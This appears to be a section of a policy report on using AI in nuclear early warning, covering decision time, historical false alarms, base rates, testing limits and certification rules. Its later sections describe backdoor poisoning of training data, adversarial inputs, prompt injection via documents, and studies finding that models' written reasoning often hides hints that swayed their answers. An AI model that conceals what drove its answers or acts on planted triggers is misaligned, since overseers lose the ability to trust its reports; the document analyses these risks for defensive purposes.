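Hays presents the argument that AI would provide more time to decide. Properly designed software could make warning data clearer and more certain, which would allow longer conferences with more people. The extra time would come from shortening assessment. The president would gain that time only if assessment is slow for reasons that software can fix, officers accept the result without repeating the work, and the deadline for the order stays the same.

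Much of the delay has little to do with computing. Assessment takes three minutes in Blair's timetable, while finding people and connecting them takes up to five. Instant assessment would raise the president's decision time from seven minutes to ten at most. In the submarine case, it would reduce the shortfall from five minutes to two, which would still leave too little time for a full launch before impact. Software also cannot make a radar detect a missile below the horizon. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, similarly argues that AI might bring only incremental improvements to an already advanced early-warning system.

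AI might help more by improving how the president uses the available time. A president may spend much of those seven minutes asking whether the attack is real, so better evidence at minute 4 would leave more time to decide what to do. Agahi thinks this help would be limited too, because AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a genuine threat.

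### Who gets the saved minutes

The table shows Blair's land-based case under four assumptions about what would happen if AI cut assessment from three minutes to one. The two-minute saving and the changes that follow it are invented for illustration.

| What happens next | Minutes available | Minutes used | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 9 | Up to 9 | The president and advisers |
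| Planners require the order two minutes earlier | 7 | Up to 7 | Missile crews, who have longer to launch |
| A rival's missiles arrive three minutes sooner | 6 | Up to 6 | The rival |
| The president accepts a machine's verdict after three minutes | 9 | 3 | Nobody |

Officials would tighten procedures if they took faster information as a reason to demand faster action, and the history of warning satellites suggests that they might. The satellites nearly doubled the warning time, and planners used the extra time to make launch on warning practical. Soviet officials at first dismissed the option because their sensors were too poor, but Blair argued that it became central to their posture as the sensors improved. The precedent is imperfect because the satellites also gave American presidents some extra time, and AI would save far less than the roughly 15 minutes that the satellites added.

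Conventional war offers a more recent comparison. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 said people might be unable to keep up with checking AI targeting. Agahi says that AI greatly shortened the targeting process during the 2026 war against Iran. She cites the strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about relying on AI assessments without adequately verifying the intelligence behind them. The comparison is limited, though, because a targeting staff that saves an hour can use it to attack something else, while a president facing a single missile warning has no other targets to move on to. For the president, pressure to use the saved time to act faster would have to come from the launch deadline.

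A rival's use of AI could reduce American decision time in this budget only by helping the rival strike from closer range, delay detection or disrupt one of the steps, because AI would not make its missiles fly faster. *America Needs a Dead Hand*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, attributes "attack-time compression" to hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and weaponised AI. The first two can cut warning time without AI. A faster rival might have more effect before anyone launches, because leaders who expect to lose a race may act earlier in a crisis.

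Daryl Kimball writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Association, 2026) that he expects AI-enabled warfare to leave less time for human judgement. Shanahan thinks the risks of much faster nuclear timelines probably outweigh the benefits. These are expert judgements about systems that nobody has tested in a nuclear crisis, so they cannot establish how many minutes a rival would take from a decision.

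An early machine verdict could shorten the discussion without changing the deadline, but only if the people on the call treated the verdict as the answer. The American procedure does little to protect discussion. Blair wrote that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the emergency conference in time, both in exercises and in real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. Shanahan warns that leaders in an emergency may be unable to stop and ask how far AI has influenced the intelligence they receive. Kimball fears that commanders will receive menus of options from an algorithm and neglect more creative solutions.

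Of these possible losses, the tightening of procedures has the strongest historical support. It is also the easiest for a government to prevent, because the government writes the procedures. It could, for example, reserve any saved minutes for the president and advisers, or forbid a launch order until the radars had reported. Without such a rule, faster assessment might not give leaders more time.

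### Waiting out the attack

The United States could gain more time without AI by no longer trying to launch before impact. Its submarines already launch later, starting between minutes 35 and 40 in Blair's timetable, after the first Russian warheads have landed. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), the political scientist Michael Horowitz thought the United States was unlikely to build an AI-based nuclear command system, mostly because the government trusts its second-strike force, the weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate.

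Winnefeld proposed a way to use that force, which he called "decide under attack". The president would order a response while the enemy missiles were still in flight, but submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles would not carry it out for a few hours. The president could cancel the order if the warning proved false, and the order would stand if a real attack killed the president.

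The order would still have to go out before impact, but the missiles could launch afterward. This frees the seven minutes needed for launching, so the president would have 14 minutes to decide in a land-based attack instead of seven, and two minutes in a submarine attack instead of a five-minute shortfall. Instant AI assessment could add only three minutes. The president would also have a chance to correct a mistake. Winnefeld accepted one remaining danger, which he thought was minuscule: after a false warning and a presidential order, the command network might fail, or the president might become incapacitated with no successor available to cancel the order.

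Waiting has military disadvantages. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the Pentagon, argues that a quick strike may reduce an enemy's nuclear forces before it uses them, or let the United States use its own before losing them. IDA accepts that a president can always wait, but says that waiting may sometimes leave the country in a worse situation. A full ride-out, in which no order is given until the attack is over, also requires that someone with the authority to give the order survives and can still communicate it. Winnefeld's version avoids that problem by having the president give the order in advance.

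Defenders of prompt launch also say that it deters attack. In 1970 Harold Brown, later defence secretary, argued that the mere possibility of prompt launch would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". The Congressional Research Service reports the view that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence, and that a president would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack. Winnefeld would keep the prompt option for cases where the president was certain. The Department of Defense separately objects to lowering alert levels, saying that doing so could give an adversary more reason to attack or to raise its own readiness as a threat.

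American restraint would not necessarily give a Russian leader more time. The National Security Archive takes remarks President Putin made in 2018 as a strong sign that Russia plans to strike back on warning of an attack. If so, a false alarm in Moscow could still start a war.

A country can rely on its submarines to retaliate only while they stay hidden. Shanahan warns that AI able to reliably locate submarines or mobile missile launchers could weaken confidence in retaliation and increase the incentive to strike first. If a government doubted that its submarines would survive, it would have a stronger reason to launch its land-based missiles on warning.

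## False alarms and the problem of rare events

A government that might launch on warning has to trust the warning, and so far every warning of a nuclear missile attack has been false. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, two American senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), counted the alarms for the 18 months to June 1980. Duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences, about seven a day, after a sensor picked up something harmless or a crew changed its settings. They held another 147 to judge possible threats to North America. Four alarms led to a threat assessment conference with more senior officers, but nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

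Two of those four alarms came from real objects. One was a spent rocket body falling out of orbit, and the other was a Soviet submarine missile, fired in a training exercise, that at first seemed to be heading towards the United States. Computers caused the remaining two, in November 1979 and June 1980.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Missile crews received a preliminary warning and at least ten fighters took off, according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The president's emergency command aircraft also took off, without him. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software simulating a Soviet attack was running as a test of NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the live warning display. The Archive calls the usual explanation, that someone loaded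 a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. Officers ended the alert within minutes, after raw satellite data and a check with the radars showed no missiles.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at about 2.26 a.m. Washington time, when a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. A 46-cent chip had failed in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. To check that the lines were working, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos at random. NORAD's own staff could not see the error because they had no display of what they were transmitting.

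Strategic Air Command ordered its bomber crews to start their engines, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts saw different numbers. Even so, the alert lasted more than half an hour, according to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified records. A Russian missile could have arrived in that time. The fault returned on 6 June, when NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to look for it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

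This alarm may be the one in a famous story from the memoir of Robert Gates, the former CIA director. Gates wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call at 3 a.m. and was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned that the attack was not real. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979, but Forden says the November alarm began shortly before 9 a.m., so the hour fits June 1980 better.

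The Soviet alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. The Soviet Union had accepted its warning satellites for service only the previous December. The satellites watched the American missile fields at a slant, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space and clouds would reflect less sunlight into the sensor. That night the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up so that the reflection from high clouds was unusually strong. The software reported one launch and then several more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, saw no missiles in the satellite's picture and reported that the alarm was false. He also reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles, and he knew the system was new and unreliable.

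Accounts differ on how much depended on Petrov. Forden writes that he refused to pass the alert to his superiors. Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, concludes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that the alarm had apparently reached the General Staff automatically, before Petrov gave his assessment. Podvig thinks officers higher up would probably have recognised the error anyway. Soviet procedure was also to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching, so the most serious likely step was a "preliminary command", which would let a later launch order reach the forces. This picture of the Soviet system is more reassuring than Blair's, but it may not describe Russia today, because since 2020 Russian doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch among the grounds for using nuclear weapons. Podvig suspects that the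 basic procedure has changed little.

On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a research rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explained why the rocket looked like a Trident missile launched from an American submarine. Its speed and height were similar, it dropped its nose cone at about the same point, and a burnt-out stage trailed behind it much as a Trident's would. The rocket was flying away from Russia, but it crossed the path that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion on that path could have blinded the radars before the main attack. Norway had announced the launch, but Podvig thinks the notice probably never reached the radar operators.

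Forden and colleagues infer that Russian satellites reassured Moscow by showing no launches from the American missile fields. The satellites did not reliably cover the oceans, so they could not rule out an attack by submarines. This may be why Russian leaders reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, but Podvig doubts that the alarm reached him on the day of the launch. *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (Russia Matters, 2020) collects assessments of the danger that range from a former CIA official's "single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age" to Podvig's rating of three out of ten.

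Each false alarm started in a different part of the system, and engineers repaired each fault after it had caused an alarm. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the American repairs. NORAD built a separate test facility for $16 million, changed the format of the line-check messages and added a display of its outgoing warnings. Harold Brown, by then defence secretary, still warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might cause another false alert. He was right to be cautious, since GAO reported in 1985 that "the false events have not stopped".

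### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

An alarm from a very good detector can still be almost certainly false. The reason is the base rate, which is how often an event occurs at all, before anyone considers an alarm or test result. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines the base rate with the quality of the detector:

chance of attack after an alarm = (D × A) ÷ [(D × A) + F × (1 − A)]

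Here A is the chance of an attack as judged before the alarm, D is the chance that the detector reports a real attack, and F is the chance that it raises an alarm when there is no attack.

Imagined figures show how rare events produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 99.9 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 cases without an attack. If one case in a million is an attack, a billion cases would include 1,000 attacks, and the detector would report 999 of them. It would also raise about 100,000 false alarms because nearly all the cases involve no attack, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

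If the chance of an attack were one in 1,000 before the alarm, an alarm from the same detector would raise it to 91 per cent. This helps explain why a false alarm is more dangerous in a crisis. A chip is no less likely to fail then, but leaders who already expect an attack have more reason to believe the false alarm it causes. The National Security Archive describes a similar argument by the political scientist Scott Sagan, that if the alarms of 1979 and 1980 had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension, officers might have been jumpier and launched their bombers.

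No nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so officials cannot measure A from past frequency and have to estimate it by judging the adversary. Two advisers who put the prior chance at one in a million and one in 1,000 would conclude from the same alarm that the chance of a real attack was 1 per cent and 91 per cent respectively. More accurate sensors would narrow this gap, but it would still be large with any single detector of realistic quality. Petrov's reasoning followed the same logic as the rule. He thought a surprise attack unlikely to begin with, knew that the system made mistakes, and expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles.

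The two-sensor rule is valuable because a second sensor can overcome a low base rate. The table continues the invented example of a billion cases that include 1,000 attacks. It counts only alarms that every sensor in the row reports, and assumes that the sensors miss real attacks independently of each other.

| Evidence | Real attacks reported | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
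| One sensor | 999 | About 100,000 | 1% |
| Two sensors with independent errors | 998 | About 10 | 99% |
| Two sensors, the second wrong in a tenth of the cases where the first is | 998 | About 10,000 | 9% |
| The same shared errors, but each sensor raises ten times fewer false alarms | 998 | About 1,000 | 50% |

Errors are independent when a mistake by one sensor makes a mistake by the other no more likely. If each sensor gives a false alarm once in 10,000 cases and their errors are independent, both give one together once in 100 million cases. If the second sensor repeats a tenth of the first one's mistakes, the combined rate rises to one in 100,000 and most of the benefit disappears. In the last row, both sensors are ten times less prone to false alarms, but a joint alarm is still much less trustworthy than one from the two cruder sensors with independent errors.

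### One model for all the sensors

Few natural events will cause false readings from both a satellite and a radar, but the two can still share a power supply, a communication line or software. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 both arose in the computers and links that handled the sensors' data, after the sensors had worked correctly. A rule about sensors protects against errors like these only if somebody can see each sensor's data as it was before it reached the faulty equipment.

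In 1980, officers could check a warning against a second source. Hart and Goldwater explain that the warning satellites and the newest coastal radars sent data directly to all four main command posts, while NORAD sent its own analysis of the same data separately. The false missiles appeared only on the display fed by NORAD. Before the alarms, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. Afterward, he was told to compare the direct data with NORAD's version first under most conditions, which he could do only because he received both.

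A single AI model that combines all the feeds could remove that comparison or make it less useful. A programming error in the model would affect its reading of both the satellite and the radar, and flawed training examples might cause it to misjudge both. The model might also use one sensor to interpret the other. For example, after a satellite reports a plume, the model could lower its threshold for treating a faint radar echo as a missile. This is sensible if the plume was real, but if it was sunlight on a cloud, the radar's "confirmation" partly repeats the satellite's mistake.

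There can be good reasons to combine the feeds. A well-designed model could apply Bayes' rule, a method for combining evidence, more consistently than a tired officer. It could also detect when a radar echo and a heat signal do not match in time or place. But to equal the two independent sensors in the example, the fused system as a whole would have to raise false alarms in no more than one in 100 million cases.

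Testing could hardly establish such a rate. To be 95 per cent confident of it, engineers would need about 300 million independent cases with no false alarms. Older American warning satellites scanned the Earth about once every ten seconds, so one satellite would need about 95 years to make that many scans, and successive scans are too alike to count as independent cases. Simulated cases are much quicker to produce, but they test the model only against events its designers thought of.

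A safer design would keep the direct feeds and use the fused assessment as a supplement. Separate teams could also train one model for the satellites and another for the radars, using different data, so that the two would be less likely to make the same mistake. The Defense Innovation Unit requires a record of data sources, but that record would not make two readings independent if one model had produced both.

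The Soviet response to the 1983 false alarm shows that designers can reduce shared errors even between sensors of the same kind. According to Forden and colleagues, the Soviets probably added satellites in a second type of orbit partly because reflected sunlight would rarely cause false detections from both orbits at once. All the satellites still relied on infrared light, so other errors could affect both groups, but they no longer shared the viewing angle that had led to the false alarm.

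### Training for an attack nobody has seen

Machine learning works best with many examples of whatever the model has to recognise, but there are no examples of a nuclear missile attack. Engineers have recordings of test flights, space launches and conventional missiles, including the Iraqi Scuds that American satellites detected during the Gulf War in 1991. They can use these to train a model to recognise a rocket plume, but the recordings contain little about hundreds of simultaneous launches, or about how the data would look after an enemy had damaged some of the sensors.

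Harmless events, by contrast, are so plentiful that the usual measure of success, the share of correct answers, is almost useless. A program that always reported "no attack" would have been right every time so far. Engineers can give the rare examples more weight during training, but when those examples come from tests and simulations, the model learns to recognise those rather than real attacks.

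With simulation, designers can vary the number of missiles, switch off a radar or add clouds, and repeat the exercise millions of times, but they also have to decide how an enemy would attack. Both Petrov and the American officers in 1980 dismissed their alarms partly because the reported numbers did not look like the attack they expected. Hart and Goldwater worried about the reverse case, and asked whether the American officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of false data. A model trained on simulated mass attacks might likewise dismiss a real attack that was small or unusual.

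The 1979 alarm was difficult to recognise as false from the display because it showed a realistic simulation of an attack. A model trained on similar simulations and shown only that display would probably have classified it as a real attack. Podvig describes two comparable Soviet incidents. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his computer in training mode for a visiting party official without telling his superiors, and every higher command centre received a warning of missiles from China. The army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, another Soviet computer treated the path of an American missile, stored for calibration, as a real flight. The remedy in all three cases is to keep simulated data away from live systems, which is harder to guarantee if engineers regularly retrain a live model on simulations.

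A model may also fail on an input unlike anything in its training data. Forden suggests that the alignment of 1983 may have been the first since the Soviet satellites entered service. If so, the previous months of data contained no example of it. The 1995 rocket was much larger than any that scientists had launched from that site. Both systems relied on older software, but more flexible software would have had the same gap in its data. A learning model usually gives an answer whether or not its training data included anything similar, and its confidence score may be high even when the answer is wrong. Engineers can add a second program to flag unfamiliar inputs, but they then have to test that program on events nobody has anticipated. An adversary could also create unfamiliar inputs on purpose.

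### What machine learning could improve

Machine learning would not necessarily make warning worse. The senators' figures show how much sorting the system already requires. A satellite must be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so it also picks up many other sources of heat. Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem". The satellites of 1980 already compared new heat signals with those of earlier Soviet launches, so the signature matching that Agahi lists among AI's possible uses would extend an old method. A learning model could compare more features at once and learn how clouds, fires and sunlight look at different hours and seasons.

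In the invented example, if software cut one sensor's false alarms to a tenth without missing more attacks, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 1 per cent to 9 per cent. If it did the same for two sensors and they remained independent, joint false alarms would fall from about 100 in ten billion cases to one. Officers would also have fewer false alarms to discuss each day.

The four historical cases give the idea more mixed support. Software trained on several years of satellite images might have recognised the sunlight in 1983, but the Soviet system had been in service for only nine months. In 1995, delivering Norway's letter to the radar crew would have helped most. In 1979, a program that compared the warning display with the raw sensor data would have found the contradiction at once, without machine learning.

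The chip failure of 1980 is the strongest argument for software that looks for faulty equipment. On 28 May, the display at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds, and another command post's display showed 9,000. NORAD began investigating but had not found the fault by the time of the main alarm on 3 June. A monitoring program might have connected the two readings and located the equipment they had in common. Yet NORAD solved most of the problem with fixed rules, by adding error-checking codes and a program that compared each outgoing message with the original. There would also have been few past faults to train a learning model on. NORAD staff thought that computers or communication equipment sent false information two or three times a year, but they kept no records of it before June 1980.

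No measured results appear to be public for any of the AI uses that Agahi describes. Northrop Grumman's software for removing false missile tracks is the most developed, but outsiders do not know how many false tracks it removes or how many real ones it discards. The second figure matters because any filter can reduce false alarms by ignoring more signals. How many missed signals a government can tolerate depends on its plans. If it is prepared to wait until after an attack to respond, it can set the filter strictly, because it could still retaliate after missing a warning. A government that relies on launching before impact has to let more doubtful signals through, so the same software will give it more false alarms.

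Making the system more reliable could also make operators too ready to believe a false alarm. Podvig says the poor reputation of Soviet warning equipment helped reduce the danger, because operators expected it to malfunction and doubted its alarms. Software that removed nearly all the routine errors would give later operators good reason to believe the next alarm. Their trust would be justified for the kinds of error the software had learned to remove, but the software might be no better than the old equipment at recognising a new kind.

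## Opaque models that cannot be fully explained or tested

When an alarm from older software looks wrong, engineers can trace it to a rule or a broken part, as NORAD's staff eventually did in 1980. If they trace a trained model's alarm the same way, they find only a list of numbers, which does little to explain it. An operator who has learned to trust the model will have little basis for judging its output when it fails in a new way.

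### What an officer would need to know

After a false alarm, an engineer can find and change the line of code responsible in a fixed-rule program, but a neural network, the most common kind of model in current AI, has no such line. It multiplies the sensor readings by numbers called weights, combines the results and passes them through many more layers, each with its own weights, to produce a score. Engineers can print every weight and repeat the arithmetic exactly without learning why the score was high. Usually no single weight stands for brightness, or for sunlight on a cloud. Each weight affects the response to many different inputs, so changing it to correct one error may cause others.

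An officer with a few minutes to challenge the score would need answers to questions like these:

- Which sensor readings did the score depend on, and would it stay high without one of them?
- Did the training data contain anything like this event?
- How often have earlier alerts with the same score been right?
- Has anyone changed the model or its data feeds since the last full test?

Engineers can prepare for some of these questions by running the model again without the radar feed to see whether the score falls, and by keeping a log of versions. The question about earlier alerts has no useful answer for nuclear attacks, because there have been none.

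Hays thinks commanders and civilian leaders must understand why a system produces a given assessment. He recommends designs with visible logical steps, and independent audits in which testers try to make the system fail. He accepts that AI may become harder to explain as it grows more capable, and names company secrecy and excessive compartmentalisation as obstacles. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that the people building the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

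### What nuclear certification requires

American rules for nuclear software assume that somebody can read it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) sets four standards for nuclear surety. Measures must be in place to prevent:

1. a nuclear explosion in an accident;
2. deliberate arming or launch without a valid order;
3. inadvertent arming or launch;
4. unauthorised access, physical or digital, that could lead to the loss or misuse of a weapon.

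The same instruction requires software to be formally certified before it is used in nuclear operations. The standards had not changed in substance since 1960, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, and the new version accounts for digital threats. Under the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), both departments must judge the weapons' safety, security and control.

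The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended 2022) contains the detailed software rules for bombers and land-based missiles. The most sensitive software, such as a program that passes on an arming command, can require a review by an organisation independent of the developer. The reviewers examine the source code, which should be "intelligible and easily audited". In the strictest kind of review, they look for sabotage as well as mistakes, and must check that the software does what it has authority to do "and nothing else". They may not share their methods with the developers, and the developers may not hire a former reviewer for the same work for at least three years. Finally, the reviewers should rebuild the program themselves and compare it bit for bit with the delivered version.

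The manual counts data files and external parameters that affect a weapon's operation as software, so it would probably cover a model's weights. But a reviewer could audit every line of the code that runs a network and learn almost nothing about how the network will respond to a particular input. Some of the usual checks also become less useful. The manual forbids unused code, and the preferred way to find it is to check that tests execute every statement. A simple network runs nearly all its code on every input, so it would pass this check after one test.

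The table applies some of the main rules to three kinds of model. The verdicts are inferences from the wording and do not come from the Air Force.

| Rule | Narrow model, fixed after training | Model retrained often | Commercial language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can understand the software | The code, but not the weights | The code, but not the weights | Often neither, if the company keeps them private |
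| Only the certified version enters service | Fits | Every new version needs certification | Fits only if the military holds a fixed copy |
| Software cannot modify its own instructions | Fits | Fits only if retraining takes place outside the live system | Fits if the copy is fixed |
| No continuous delivery of updates | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit if the company keeps updating it |
| Developers fully review any commercial source code | Applies only to bought-in parts | Applies only to bought-in parts | Does not fit without the company's cooperation |

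A programme that cannot meet a rule may ask for a deviation. The rules are also changing. Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* describes a three-day meeting in 2025 at which more than 80 specialists worked on a new version of the manual. They wanted to keep up with emerging technology and give developers more flexibility.

The published rules apply mainly to software that handles data used to target, arm, launch, release, authorise or monitor a weapon. Aircraft mission-planning software is exempt because the operator shows human intent by entering the target data into the weapon system. The exemption is reasonable if the operator chose the target independently, but an AI planning tool could propose the target and strongly influence the choice without connecting to a certified system. The classified directives on command systems may deal with this,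 though outsiders cannot check.

Under the Department of the Air Force manual, a navigation component may need less review if the weapon combines its data with an independent source that works on a different physical principle. The software that combines the two would most likely need the strictest review, because it can affect the final result whatever data the sources provide. This provision would suit early warning well, where a model that merges satellite and radar warnings would need closer scrutiny than either sensor.

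### How many trials it takes

If reviewers cannot learn much by reading a model, they have to rely on testing it. Let p be the chance of a failure in one trial. The chance of getting through n independent trials without any failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n when p is small

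If a system completes n trials without failing, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, they can therefore say that the rate is below about one in 1,000. To show that it is below one in a million, they need about three million such trials. If the system fails once, they need about 4.7 million trials.

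A computer running one simulated trial per second would finish three million in five weeks, and several computers could do it faster. At the 1980 rate of about seven routine warning conferences a day, collecting three million live trials would take nearly 1,200 years.

Retraining changes a model's weights, so strictly speaking testing has to start again with each new version. Engineers may reasonably assume that a small update has left most of the model's behaviour unchanged, but they cannot confirm this by reading the new weights. Ordinary software also needs retesting after a change, but its reviewers can study the code and sometimes rule out a whole class of failures without a test.

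The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the cases the model will handle in use, but simulated nuclear attacks may not resemble real ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative makes the broader point that earlier safety reviews assumed engineers could adequately test and validate a technology, which may no longer be true.

### Crafted inputs, corrupted data and false statements

Random trials estimate how often a model fails on ordinary inputs, but an adversary can search for unusual inputs that make it fail. An image-recognition model may misclassify a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which changes affect its output most. An attacker without a copy can train a similar model and find changes that mislead it, which may also mislead the original.

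Deceiving a missile-warning model would be harder than editing a picture, because the attacker would have to alter a real heat signal or radar echo, or break into a data link. A state planning a surprise attack would want the model to miss its missiles, while a third party hoping to provoke a war might want a false alarm. Language models are also vulnerable because they receive a user's request and the documents to be summarised as one stream of text, so an instruction hidden in a captured document or on a web page may change the summary.

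An attacker can also corrupt the training data. A few altered examples may teach a model to respond wrongly to a particular pattern while behaving normally on everything else. Ordinary tests will miss the fault unless they happen to include the pattern. Reviewers can search a normal program for suspicious lines, but the effect of sabotage in a network may be spread across many weights.

The Department of the Air Force manual requires developers to obtain the tools that turn source code into machine code in ways that prevent similar tampering, for example through "blind buys", in which the supplier cannot tell that the tools are for a nuclear weapon. Hiding the buyer's purpose would not protect a commercial language model trained on public text, because an attacker could plant material in that text without knowing who would eventually use the model. Secret training data, such as recordings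 of Russian and Chinese missile tests, could in principle be manipulated too. Those countries stage the launches, so either could show American sensors a pattern in peacetime that it would avoid in war.

Language models can also fail without any interference. They learn to produce likely text, and a likely sentence may be false. An intelligence summary written by a model could mention a missile unit that appears in none of the sources, in the same assured tone as the rest. The reader would need some sign that this sentence was less reliable than the others. The model's written reasoning and its stated confidence are two possible signs.

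### What the written reasoning leaves out

Many recent language models write a chain of reasoning before they answer. An officer could check that reasoning step by step if it reliably showed what produced the answer.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether 12 models with public weights acknowledged hints that influenced their answers. He inserted six kinds of hint into 498 multiple-choice questions, including suggested answers and information supposedly taken from the grading system. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 runs. The share of these runs in which the written reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best. Among the six kinds of hint, the rate was lowest for those that played on consistency, at 35.5 per cent.

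The final answers were even less informative. In a simpler keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the answers. An officer who saw only the answer would usually see no mention of what had influenced it.

The exact percentages are uncertain. When Young classified the same cases in three ways, the overall rates at which models acknowledged a hint's influence differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. He also cites 2025 research by Chen and colleagues, who found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives a figure below 20 per cent for what appears to be the same research. The tests used quiz questions with planted hints, so they cannot give an error rate for military use. But even the best model in Young's test failed to mention the hint's influence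 in about a tenth of cases.

Such an omission could lead an officer to count one piece of evidence twice. Suppose a model reads an analyst's report of missile preparations and then reaches the same conclusion from satellite pictures. If the report influenced the model but its written reasoning mentions only the pictures, the officer may treat the report and the model's conclusion as independent evidence. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that incomplete reasoning may still be informative enough to reveal unsafe behaviour. An officer can therefore treat an error in the reasoning as a warning, but sound reasoning does not prove that the model reached its answer that way.

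### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A confidence of 94 per cent is well calibrated if about 94 of every 100 answers given with that confidence are right. Language models express their confidence in words or figures, which they generate like any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that they have learned how people express confidence, but not how often answers given with that confidence are right.

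Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models. Newer models have since replaced most of them. On average, the models stated 88 per cent confidence and answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. One test asked for a person's age at death, given only their sex and an age they had already reached. When the estimate had to fall within one year of the truth, the models' average confidence was 34.2 per cent, but the chance of success was 9.6 per cent. Across this whole test, models trained to reason did much better than the others, with average confidence within a percentage point of their score.

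Results for newer models are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 private four-choice questions, three times each. It graded them by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer adds 0.90 before averaging if given with 95 per cent confidence, but only 0.06 if given with 25 per cent. Guessing at random and always stating 25 per cent would score 0.1875.

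Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the single human tester at 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with confidence that matched its accuracy. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 even though it was among Google's newest models in the test. A military buyer would therefore have to test each model's confidence separately and could not assume that a newer version had improved it.

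Engineers can correct a model's confidence by comparing it with the results of cases kept out of training. If answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right only 70 per cent of the time, engineers can lower the figure. This works while new cases resemble the old ones. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* cites evidence that even an informative self-assessment becomes less reliable when conditions change. The Defense Innovation Unit wants alert scores, which engineers could calibrate for conventional missiles because many countries have fired them in recent wars, but not for nuclear attacks.

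### Which uses can tolerate an opaque model

Defenders of AI can reply that human judgement is opaque too. Nobody can trace an officer's decision through the brain, and people also give reasons that leave out what influenced them. Michael and colleagues note that people show the same pattern of overconfidence on hard questions. The reply is strongest for planning and intelligence summaries, where the alternative is human staff with blind spots. It is weaker for missile tracking, where the alternative includes fixed-rule software that engineers can inspect. A second officer with different experience may also catch a mistake that a second copy of the same model would tend to repeat.

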